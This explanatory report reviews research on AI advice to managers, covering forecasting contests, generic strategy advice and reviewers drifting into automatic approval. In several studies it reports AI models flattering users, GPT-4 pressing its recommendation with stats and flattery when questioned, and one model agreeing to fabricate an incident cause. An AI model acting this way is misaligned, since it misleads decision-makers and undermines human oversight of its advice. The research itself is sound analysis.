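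Well-written AI advice can also hide guesswork. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 management scenarios, ten of them strategic, and put three deliberate ambiguities in each. One scenario required a product to achieve "broad market adoption" without defining the phrase. Management experts then resolved some or all of the ambiguities, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a decision for every version. A second AI model scored the decisions from 1 to 5.

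As the number of ambiguities fell from three to none, the score for respecting the stated constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53. The score for how actionable the advice was did not change significantly, even though the advice no longer rested on guesses.

Sixteen practising managers also scored ten of the decisions, to check the AI judge. Their scores averaged 4.58, against the AI's 3.53, which suggests that managers may be more lenient judges. But the sample was small, and the managers agreed with one another very little.

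Questioning an AI system's advice within the chat may not help much. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 responded with more supporting statistics. Further questions produced apologies and flattery, then a wider range of arguments, but the conclusion stayed the same. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in.

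Walsh passes on the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat. An executive can also open a new session and ask for the case against the recommendation. If that case is just as detailed and confident, those qualities are no reason to believe either version.

### Agreement with the user's leaning

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to favour the view its user already holds. In management, it can mean accepting a bad instruction. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models three flawed directives and classified each reply. One directive defined broad adoption of a product meant to solve a global problem as 100 users in the first month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected, and the other three models went along with it. Another directive was to convert half the company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100%. Claude and Gemini challenged the arithmetic, GPT-5.1 noticed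 the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek 3.2 complied.

The last directive was to invent a cause for an incident so that a report would be ready on time. Every model except DeepSeek refused. The comparison used one scenario for each type of flaw, which produced twelve replies, too few to rank the models. Their makers have since released newer models. The comparison also tested only what the models wrote, not whether a manager would have acted on it.

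A more systematic test for sycophancy is to ask the same question in two separate sessions, leaning towards a different answer in each. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with 30 decision problems and 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy in models released since 2024. An executive team can run the same test in a few minutes by saying in one session that it leans towards closing the stores and in another that it leans towards keeping them.

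### The Nvidia forecasts

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then discussed the question with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again.

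The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more overconfident, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than its first ones. The peer group became more conservative and more accurate.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons. ChatGPT relies on historical trends, and Nvidia's share price had been rising steeply. People may defer to a system that sounds authoritative. ChatGPT lacks the emotional caution of a person who has lost money on a share, and people don't fear looking foolish in front of it, as they might with colleagues. Research by Chen and colleagues (2025) supports the point about trends. When they had language models rank shares by expected return, the models extrapolated strongly from past returns, and careful prompting reduced this only modestly, according to Princeton's summary of a talk on the work. The experiment on executives could not separate these explanations.

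The accuracy result is weaker than it first appears because it covers one share over one month, and so depends heavily on what Nvidia's price happened to do. If the price had jumped, the same optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The shift towards optimism and confidence is the more reliable finding because it does not depend on how the price moved. However, the study used a version of ChatGPT that is now at least a year and a half old, and asked about a famous share that had been rising for years.

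The experiment also had no group that thought again without consulting ChatGPT or peers. The gap between the two groups could therefore come from ChatGPT making people bolder, from peers making them more careful, or from both. For a board that already discusses its decisions, a more useful experiment would compare discussion alone with discussion after using AI. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human dialogue, but they did not test that combination.

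### Why flattery did not drive people apart

Conlon and Schwardmann found that consulting an AI made people less extreme, in an experiment with 1,500 American adults. It should have made them more extreme if AI systems mostly supply arguments for what their users already think. Each participant faced ten of 30 problems, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with an AI, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, before deciding.

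The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Without AI, the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). After a chat with the AI, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. Both groups moved towards the middle by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, though in many of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

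Few specialists had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the AI would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have biased their answers, but the margin is large.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that users expect flattery and discount it. In a simplified version of their model, the AI provides some useful information but adds a slant of size *b* towards the user's leaning. The user expects a slant of size *e* and subtracts it, which leaves an error of *b* − *e*. If people have used chatbots enough to judge the slant correctly, the error is zero. People who started on opposite sides then receive much the same information and move closer together.

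If this account is right, unexpected flattery should still work, and it did. In another condition, the researchers instructed the AI to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of arguments supporting that leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Even then, the groups did not end up further apart than people who had used no AI. Participants rated the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so AI companies have little reason to make their systems more flattering.

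Other results fit the account. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. On problems with a correct answer, people who chatted with the ordinary version made somewhat smaller errors. However, the experiment provides no direct evidence that anyone discounted flattery, and the evidence on mechanisms is mostly correlational.

These findings are compatible with the Nvidia result because the two experiments measured different things. If an AI makes optimists and pessimists more bullish by the same amount, the gap between them does not change, and a test that measures only the gap will miss the shift. People can discount a slant towards their own opinion if they know about it, but they may not know that the AI is also optimistic about technology shares. In both experiments, people became more confident after consulting AI. They became more accurate on the problems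 with correct answers in one experiment and less accurate in the other, so executives can't use their own confidence to tell whether AI has made them more accurate.

Convergence may make board meetings easier, but the chair might miss an objection they needed to hear. For example, if two directors who disagree about closing stores each consult a chatbot the night before a meeting, they may arrive with milder views without having heard each other's reasons.

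### Advisers people liked better

People can also rate an adviser highly without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a real £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person, or received no advice.

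Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI wrote about eight times as many words and was more sycophantic, affirming what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

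The study had 572 participants, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, AI advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10. Comparing averages would also miss any convergence between generous and less generous people. The study is still good evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of influence, so a company that asks its directors whether they find the AI helpful will not learn whether it changed a vote.

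When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A company that tests an AI system with neutral questions before buying it may therefore get quite different advice once executives start explaining what they have in mind.

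### How far this carries over to executives

Most of these participants were ordinary adults who made small choices online, alone and in private. Executives differ from them in ways that could make AI advice more or less influential.

Executives have staff, which may be the most important difference between them and the participants in these experiments. To discount an AI's flattery, a reader has to know what opinion the AI was given. Someone who types a question knows which way they leaned, but an executive who reads an analyst's paper does not know what the analyst typed. If the analyst believed that the chief executive wanted to close stores and told the AI so, the slant reaches the board as neutral analysis, and the directors have no reason to discount it. Companies commonly work this way, but no experiment described here tested it. Keeping the prompts with the paper would at least let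 a director check what the AI was told.

Staff can also help executives catch errors and omissions in AI advice, help that online participants did not have. A finance department can recalculate a forecast, and a property director who has visited a store can point out what a summary of it left out.

Higher stakes give executives more reason to check AI advice, but they often bring time pressure, and the pathologists relied more on the AI's number when they were under time pressure. Familiarity with chatbots might protect executives. In the central banks' survey, nearly three-quarters of executives used AI in a typical week, so most would count as regular users by Conlon and Schwardmann's standard. That familiarity should help them discount flattery, but not a slant they don't know about.

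Executives also have positions to defend. A chief executive who told investors in March that the stores would stay open cannot easily accept in June that they should close, whereas a participant loses nothing by changing their mind about sharing three dollars. The executive might use AI to collect arguments for the announced plan. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices tied to a person's identity, and public commitments like this one seem a likely example.

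Direct evidence from company leaders is mostly anecdotal. *‘I thought I was in control’* (Ganglani, 2026) reports remarks by Xiankun Wu, founder of the start-up Kuse, at a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026. Wu had delegated many tasks to AI, grew tired of reviewing the results and often just approved them. Wu recalled thinking "it was me in charge" before realising that AI's "cognitive influence has been everywhere". AI had also helped prepare Wu's remarks for the panel.

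This is one person's recollection, and Wu named no decision that would have gone differently. Kuse also sells what it markets as AI employees, so a story about how much influence AI can have may partly serve its interests. But Wu described influence that built up gradually over many small choices that each felt personal, which a short experiment would miss. Wu also gave an example of resisting the AI, which had suggested telling the audience that the most important human skills will be agency, judgement and taste. Wu decided that this was wrong and chose empathy instead, though only after reading the AI's list.

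## How good is AI's strategic judgement?

AI advice improves a team's decisions if the AI is right more often than the team when the two disagree. Tests of the advice give mixed results. In a forecasting contest in late 2025, the best AI models clearly beat experienced managers, but there is little evidence that AI can fit a strategy to a particular firm.

A retailer deciding whether to close stores has to forecast which plan will succeed, assess its managers' proposals, and choose a plan that suits its leases, staff and competitive position. An AI system can be good at one of these kinds of judgement and poor at another. For example, it might predict well which products shoppers will like but recommend a plan that the company can't carry out.

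### A forecasting contest with unknown results

Testing AI on past decisions is unreliable because a model may have read how they turned out. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* avoids this by using live campaigns on Kickstarter, where people pledge money towards products still in development. The researchers took 30 American technology projects that launched after the training data of every model in the study ended. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and archived them publicly before the results came in.

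Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far. The nineteen models came from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers turned each model's 870 comparisons into a ranking.

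The researchers recruited 346 American managers online, had each judge three pairs of projects, and combined their answers into one ranking. Separately, three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they could not consult an AI.

The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

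| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and the average across all 19 models was about 0.51. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on most standard tests of AI ability but scored near the bottom of the AI group here, so a company that chose its forecaster by general reputation could easily have picked a mediocre one.

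Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just outside the usual 5% threshold), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. The researchers repeated the test on 26 later projects with only the AI models. Gemini scored 0.63 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, scored 0.69, but GPT-5 Mini fell to 0.49. The best models evidently have some skill at this task, although their ranking is uncertain.

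### How hard was the contest?

Part of the ranking was easy, because in the published results the 13 physical products usually raised more than the 17 apps, websites and other software projects. By a rough count, always picking the physical product, and tossing a coin when both projects were of the same kind, would have put about 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor managed. The same rule gets about 67% on the later projects. Such rules are easier to spot afterwards, and the managers evidently didn't apply this one consistently. Still, the best model's lead over this rule was about ten percentage points, much smaller than its lead over the managers.

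An investor also cares more about finding the few big winners than about ranking the failures correctly. The researchers therefore added up the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects and compared it with the total for the five that raised the most. The managers' combined ranking captured 85% of that total, in the same range as the better models, while the best investor captured 50%. But this measure is fragile because two projects, a control ring for keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the total. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked both.

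### Adding a human opinion

Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than that of Gemini's ranking alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* calls this an "augmentation trap". If a system is much better than the people who check it, their corrections can make its answers worse.

The people would still be right fairly often when they disagreed with the model. If a model gets 79% of pairs right, an investor gets 67% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 40% of pairs, and the investor will be right in about 35% of those disagreements. The investor would improve on the model only by knowing which disagreements they were right about.

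Averaging two finished rankings is also different from letting people consult an AI while they think. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* tested the second approach with 348 people who evaluated start-ups. Using a language model changed how they thought about the problem but did not significantly improve their forecasts. An AI that forecasts well may therefore be of little help to people who discuss a problem with it, perhaps because they never ask it for a plain forecast.

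### From crowdfunding to boardrooms

The contest was more like product screening than like most board decisions. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, and its result depends on whether thousands of people like the product. Language models have learned from a lot of text about what people like to buy, which probably helps them predict that result. The result of closing 100 stores would depend much more on how well the company handled its staff and landlords, and on what its rivals did next.

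The researchers accept these limits and recommend AI mainly for sorting large numbers of similar proposals, such as possible acquisitions or research projects. A retailer could reasonably use it to rank 50 ideas for new products.

The tournament also doesn't address a common objection to AI strategists. Strategy scholars Felin and Zenger argue that innovative strategies depend on new theories about what causes success, and that such theories can't be found by analysing existing data. Every forecaster in the tournament received finished proposals, and none had to invent one.

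### Writing and judging business plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) tested whether AI could write proposals. Both of its studies used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers took ten applications to a European start-up accelerator, five successful and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions so that errors wouldn't give them away. In February 2024, 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

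The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs' plans. Evaluators recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for the accelerator, and the AI's plans about five percentage points more often. The whole advantage came from applications the accelerator had rejected, while the AI's versions of accepted plans scored about the same as the originals. GPT-3.5 could therefore bring a weak plan up to a decent standard, at least on paper, but a person had already found the problem worth solving. The comparison covered only ten problems, so the averages could differ for another set.

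The other study compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 138 business plans with those of investors who had judged them in a competition. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.52. Agreement was highest on finances (0.57) and lowest on innovation (0.21). GPT-3.5's average rating also agreed with the investors' average more closely than individual investors agreed with each other. This comparison favours GPT-3.5, however, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

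Agreeing with investors shows good judgement only if the investors are right. In the Kickstarter contest, the three investors' performance ranged from respectable to no better than chance. A system that imitated them perfectly could still be useful as an inexpensive way to screen a competition with 700 entries, but it would not necessarily be a good investor.

### The same advice for every firm

Some researchers think that AI gives every company much the same fashionable advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models choose between opposing strategies, such as differentiation (offering something distinctive at a higher price) and commoditisation (selling a standard product at the lowest cost). The models also had to choose between long-term and short-term performance, and between using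 technology to support workers and using it to replace them.

The models overwhelmingly chose differentiation, long-term thinking and supporting workers. They differed noticeably from one another on only one of the seven pairs of options, whether to explore new markets or get more out of existing ones.

The researchers then ran two sets of more than 15,000 trials, both on ChatGPT-5 alone, to see what would change its answers. Press coverage, such as *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), attributes 15,000 simulations to all seven models, but the comparison between models used only 50 runs for each model on each choice. Rewording the question changed ChatGPT-5's preference for differentiation and for supporting workers by less than 2%. It moved the answers on the other five pairs by 22%, mostly because of the order of the options.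 Adding up to several detailed sentences about the company's industry and situation moved the answers by only 11% on average, and not always away from the usual preference.

Romasanta and colleagues treat this uniformity as bias and say that a neutral model's answers would fall near the middle. But neutrality is the wrong standard for a question with so little information in it, because the adviser who is right more often can look more biased. Suppose that 70% of companies do better by differentiating. An adviser who knows nothing about a company will be right 70% of the time by always recommending differentiation, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) by recommending it at random in 70% of cases.

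Nobody knew the right answers in these trials, so the results can't show how often the models were wrong. The researchers point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, but this shows only that the strategy the models neglected sometimes works. The wording may also have affected the results, because few executives would describe their plan as "commoditisation", and a model might respond differently to "have the lowest prices in town".

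The effect of option order is more damaging, because the order in which someone types two strategies can't affect which is better. The small effect of company descriptions is also concerning, although it's hard to know how large it should have been, because a few details about a construction company may not be enough to settle whether it should compete on price.

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both strategies at once. They call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may become neither. Executives are more likely to encounter this problem than the forced choice, because they seldom tell a chatbot to pick only one option.

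McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training text. That would explain the uniform advice, and it is also compatible with the good Kickstarter forecasts. A model that reproduces common opinion well should be good at predicting what a crowd will buy. It should be less good at seeing why a particular retailer is an exception. (Whether rivals who follow the same advice damage each other is a separate question.)

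### When the right answer changes

A better test of fit is to change the facts so that the right answer changes too. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) did this with a standard stock-ordering problem. The decision is operational, but it has a known best answer.

A seller must order stock before knowing the demand, and anything left over is worthless. If each unit sells for *p* and costs *c*, the best order *q* satisfies:

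probability that demand is at most *q* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ *p*

In one version, the price was 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3 francs, the formula gives 0.75, so the best order is 225. If a unit costs 9, it gives 0.25, so the best order is 75.

GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average when the cost was low and 175 when it was high, a drop of 7 when the order should have fallen by 150. GPT-4o did much the same, ordering 176 and 169. People in a well-known earlier experiment ordered 177 and 134, a much larger adjustment than the models made but still too small. At the higher cost, an order of 75 earns about 112 francs per round on average, while an order of 175 loses about 88.

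Giving the models the formula did not remove the bias. However, these models were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and the third was a small version of Llama. A current system that can write and run a few lines of code should solve this problem easily.

The method is still useful for strategy. The retailer could ask an AI twice whether to close 100 stores, saying once that its leases are cheap to leave and once that they are ruinously expensive to leave. If the difference in cost is large enough to change the right answer but the advice stays the same, the advice must be wrong in one of the two cases.

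### Systems built for strategy

A company might hope to get better advice from a system designed for strategy than from a general chatbot. *Beyond Black Boxes* tested a simplified, three-agent version of one such system, Aristotle, in December 2024. Aristotle's AI agents guide the user through a method for setting out why a strategy should work and what would have to be true for it to succeed.

The 976 participants, managers recruited online, wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each came from.

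Plans revised with the ordinary chatbot improved by about a quarter of a point more than plans people revised alone. Aristotle produced no improvement on average, yet its users raised their estimate of their plan's chance of success by 3.3 percentage points more than people who worked alone did. The extra rise among users of the ordinary chatbot was about half as large.

Aristotle improved plans by 0.42 points among the 184 people with at least ten years of management experience. Among the 113 with doctorates, it raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points without significantly improving their plans. The difference may reflect how each group used Aristotle. In their messages, users with doctorates were more likely to hand it the whole task, and 64% of them asked it only one question. Experienced managers more often asked it to evaluate or refine their own ideas.

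The evidence is thin for the paper's conclusion that a system's design has to match its users, though the conclusion seems sensible. The 184 experienced managers were split across three groups, so the estimate of Aristotle's gain is too imprecise to show that it beat the ordinary chatbot, which improved their plans by 0.20 points. The paper's summary also says experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but in the detailed results their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with experienced managers who worked alone, a larger rise than in the sample as a whole.

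A firm choosing between a specialist system and a chatbot should have its own staff try both and have someone else rate the results.

### Advice to real businesses

All of these experiments stop before anyone carries out a plan. A trial in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead tracked the revenue and profits of small businesses. It gave a randomly chosen group of the 640 owners in the study access to a business adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp.

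On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to business performance. Businesses that had been doing well beforehand improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Later analysis pointed to how owners chose among the AI's suggestions and carried them out as the reason for this gap. An early version of the paper had suggested that owners of the weaker businesses asked for help with harder problems.

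Chatbots usually give advice as a list, which fits the later explanation. The AI lacked the judgement to choose among its suggestions, so the owner had to do it. An owner who knows the business well can pick the two useful ideas out of ten, but one who doesn't may cut prices when the margin is already too small.

This is the opposite of the accelerator result, where AI helped the weakest plans most. Evaluators there scored documents, and AI is good at improving weak documents, whereas the Kenyan owners had to act on the advice. Their businesses were tiny, so the percentages won't apply to a retailer with 400 stores. But executives at a large company who know little about a new market may be in much the same position as the weaker owners when they ask an AI how to enter it.

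### What newer models may change

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Kickstarter contest with the models of late 2026, so their skill at it can only be inferred. In the contest, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning in many subjects, tended to forecast better. Scores on tests of general knowledge and coding did not predict forecasting skill. The highest Humanity's Last Exam score among the models in the contest was 26.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

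Newer models are therefore probably better forecasters than those in the contest. It is hard to say how much better, because the link is based on 19 models and the two exam scores come from different conditions. Better reasoning should also help a model use the details of a company's situation, but researchers would need to repeat the trendslop trials to show that it does.

A company can test AI against its own executives. The retailer could ask an AI system and its property director to rank 30 stores by expected sales growth next quarter, and record both rankings before the quarter begins. It should also include a simple rule, such as last quarter's ranking, for comparison. After a few quarters, it would know whether the AI forecasts its stores better than the director does, and whether either of them beats the rule. It still wouldn't know whether the AI can tell which stores to close, because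 that depends on what would happen to sales, costs and nearby branches after a closure.

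## How does approval become automatic?

Suppose that each quarter an AI system sends the retailer's property director a list of stores to close. The director spends two days on the first list and finds one mistake, then spends an afternoon on each of the next three and finds none. By the second year, the director signs the list between meetings. The director still has formal authority over closures but has lost most of the real authority.

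Sensible, busy people check a reliable adviser less, so approval can become automatic without laziness or blind faith in computers. Two economists worked out the logic in the 1990s.

### The Aghion and Tirole model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss, here an executive, who has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, here an adviser, who can propose one. Both can put effort into finding the best project. The executive succeeds with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*.

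An informed executive picks the best option, worth *B*. An uninformed executive approves whatever an informed adviser proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. The adviser proposes its own favourite, which is worth *a* × *B* to the executive on average. The number *a* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing. The executive's expected payoff is then:

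*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a* × *B* − cost of effort

An executive who finds the answer gains *B* but gives up the *a* × *e* × *B* that the adviser would have delivered anyway, on average. The executive should therefore keep investigating until:

(1 − *a* × *e*) × *B* = marginal cost of effort

The executive follows the adviser's recommendation when the adviser is informed and the executive isn't. The adviser's real authority is the probability of this, (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the executive is informed and *e* is the probability that the adviser is.

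For example, suppose *B* is 1, *a* is 0.9, and the marginal cost of effort is *E*, so each step towards certainty costs more than the last.

| Adviser's chance of knowing (*e*) | Executive's chance of knowing (*E*) | Adviser's real authority | Executive's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

In this example, the executive with the better adviser rarely knows the answer, and the adviser usually decides. But the executive is better off, even after accounting for effort, which may be why executives don't object to losing the decision.

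A board may check even less than a single executive. In an extension of the model, several owners share the gain, and each hopes that another will do the checking. If ten directors each receive a tenth of the gain and they have the better adviser, the chance that any of them finds the answer is about 12%, compared with about 15% for a single executive.

### Where an AI adviser differs from a subordinate

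In the main version of the model, the executive and the adviser investigate at the same time. If the executive instead waits for the AI's list before starting work, and only an informed adviser makes proposals, the condition becomes (1 − *a*) × *B* = marginal cost, and *E* falls to 0.1 in the example, however often the adviser is informed. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

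But in the model, an adviser who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A chatbot will often produce a confident plan from guesses, so receiving a plan is little evidence that it is good, and checking is worth more. If a guess would lose five times what the best option earns, an executive with the better adviser should raise *E* from about 0.15 to 0.40. Losses of that size are plausible because strategic decisions are hard to reverse.

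AI systems also differ from human subordinates in how they respond to scrutiny. In the model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled works less, which gives the boss a reason to limit scrutiny. Scrutiny doesn't reduce an AI system's effort in this way, so that reason applies only to the people who work alongside the system.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to study those people. In it, staff search less hard for good options when an AI is likely to make the choice. In one simple version, with *a* still at 0.9, the company earns 0.90 without any AI. If an AI has the final say and finds the best option 44% of the time, the company earns only 0.72. The AI has to find the best option 89% of the time for the company to do as well as it would without AI. This version generously assumes that staff working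 without AI always find a good option. Still, it shows how a mediocre AI can do harm by making staff search less hard, and why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI.

### Sensible for the reviewer, bad for the company

The executive in the Aghion and Tirole example bears all the consequences of a poor choice. Most people who approve things at work don't, and they may check less than their employer would want.

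*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows this with a worker who can do a task, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and check the result. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5 and the employer's by 30% of that amount.

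Doing the task is then worth 2.0 to the worker, while handing it over unchecked is worth 3.1. The same switch lowers the value to the employer from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who is good at spotting errors would check the AI's output, but one who is bad at it gains so little from checking that it is best not to check at all. The worker in this example has no bias and knows exactly how often the AI fails.

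The model also predicts sudden changes. The worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is either all or nothing. A slightly better AI can switch a worker from doing every task to delegating every task, so a company might see no gradual decline as a warning. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also attributes overreliance to incentives, and argues that the usual design of AI advice pushes even perfectly rational people towards it.

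### Automation bias

These models leave out automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts students' work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had set it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the right one if they thought an AI, rather than a person, had set the original.

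Automation bias is weaker among people who know the subject. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing their real jobs, which included all four studies that found no bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment on pathologists, automation bias in its purest form occurred in only about 7% of cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than the general public did.

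An executive may be an expert on some parts of a board paper and a layperson on others. A finance chief who reviews a list of store closures knows how to read the accounts but may never have negotiated a lease, and so may be closer to the online workers than to the pathologists when judging the lease terms.

In the best experiment on managers, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 813 human resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. They all saw the same drafts, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The main score ran from 0 to 1 and was higher when managers caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

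Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts scored 0.48 on average, and the other labels made no significant difference in the full sample. But among managers at firms that already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label lowered the score by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. In the researchers' initial survey, 23% of managers worked at such firms.

Fortune (2026) overstated the evidence when it reported that the practice was making employees worse at their jobs. The effect appeared only in this subgroup, which had roughly 60 managers per label. The low overall scores are probably more important for executives, because the participants were senior people who reviewed documents as part of their work, and they did poorly whatever the label.

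### Ninety recommendations in an hour

The managers in that experiment had four minutes per document if they looked at all five. An executive who has to approve 90 recommendations in an hour has 40 seconds for each, which is enough to read a headline figure but not to find out where it came from.

Aghion and Tirole model overload, in which an executive who oversees several advisers gives each one less attention because the burden of effort depends on the total. With ten of the better advisers from the example, the executive would know the right answer in any one area only about 1.5% of the time. Aghion and Tirole argue that firms should accept some overload because it leaves subordinates room to show initiative. A firm whose executives are overloaded with AI recommendations does not get this benefit from the AI.

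*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review computer code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and commented 28% less, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Reviews took longer from start to finish, which the paper attributes mainly to longer queues, with less time spent on the review itself.

The paper favours habit as the explanation but can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. Fewer comments would also be harmless if the code had improved. An executive approving store closures would wait much longer for feedback than a software reviewer, who gets it when a program breaks.

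AI also makes proposals easier to write. A department that once sent the executive team two business cases a year can now send twenty, each with forecasts and appendices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. Its argument concerns fields where anyone can submit work, such as scientific publishing, but a large company where every employee has a chatbot has much the same problem. Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can keep up with the next increase. The alternative is to limit the number of proposals that reach the executive team.

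### When accepting takes one click

Software design can make approval easier than disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and participants who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) analysed millions of price recommendations that an outside company's algorithm had sent to managers at nine hotels. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with a single click, but to choose a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

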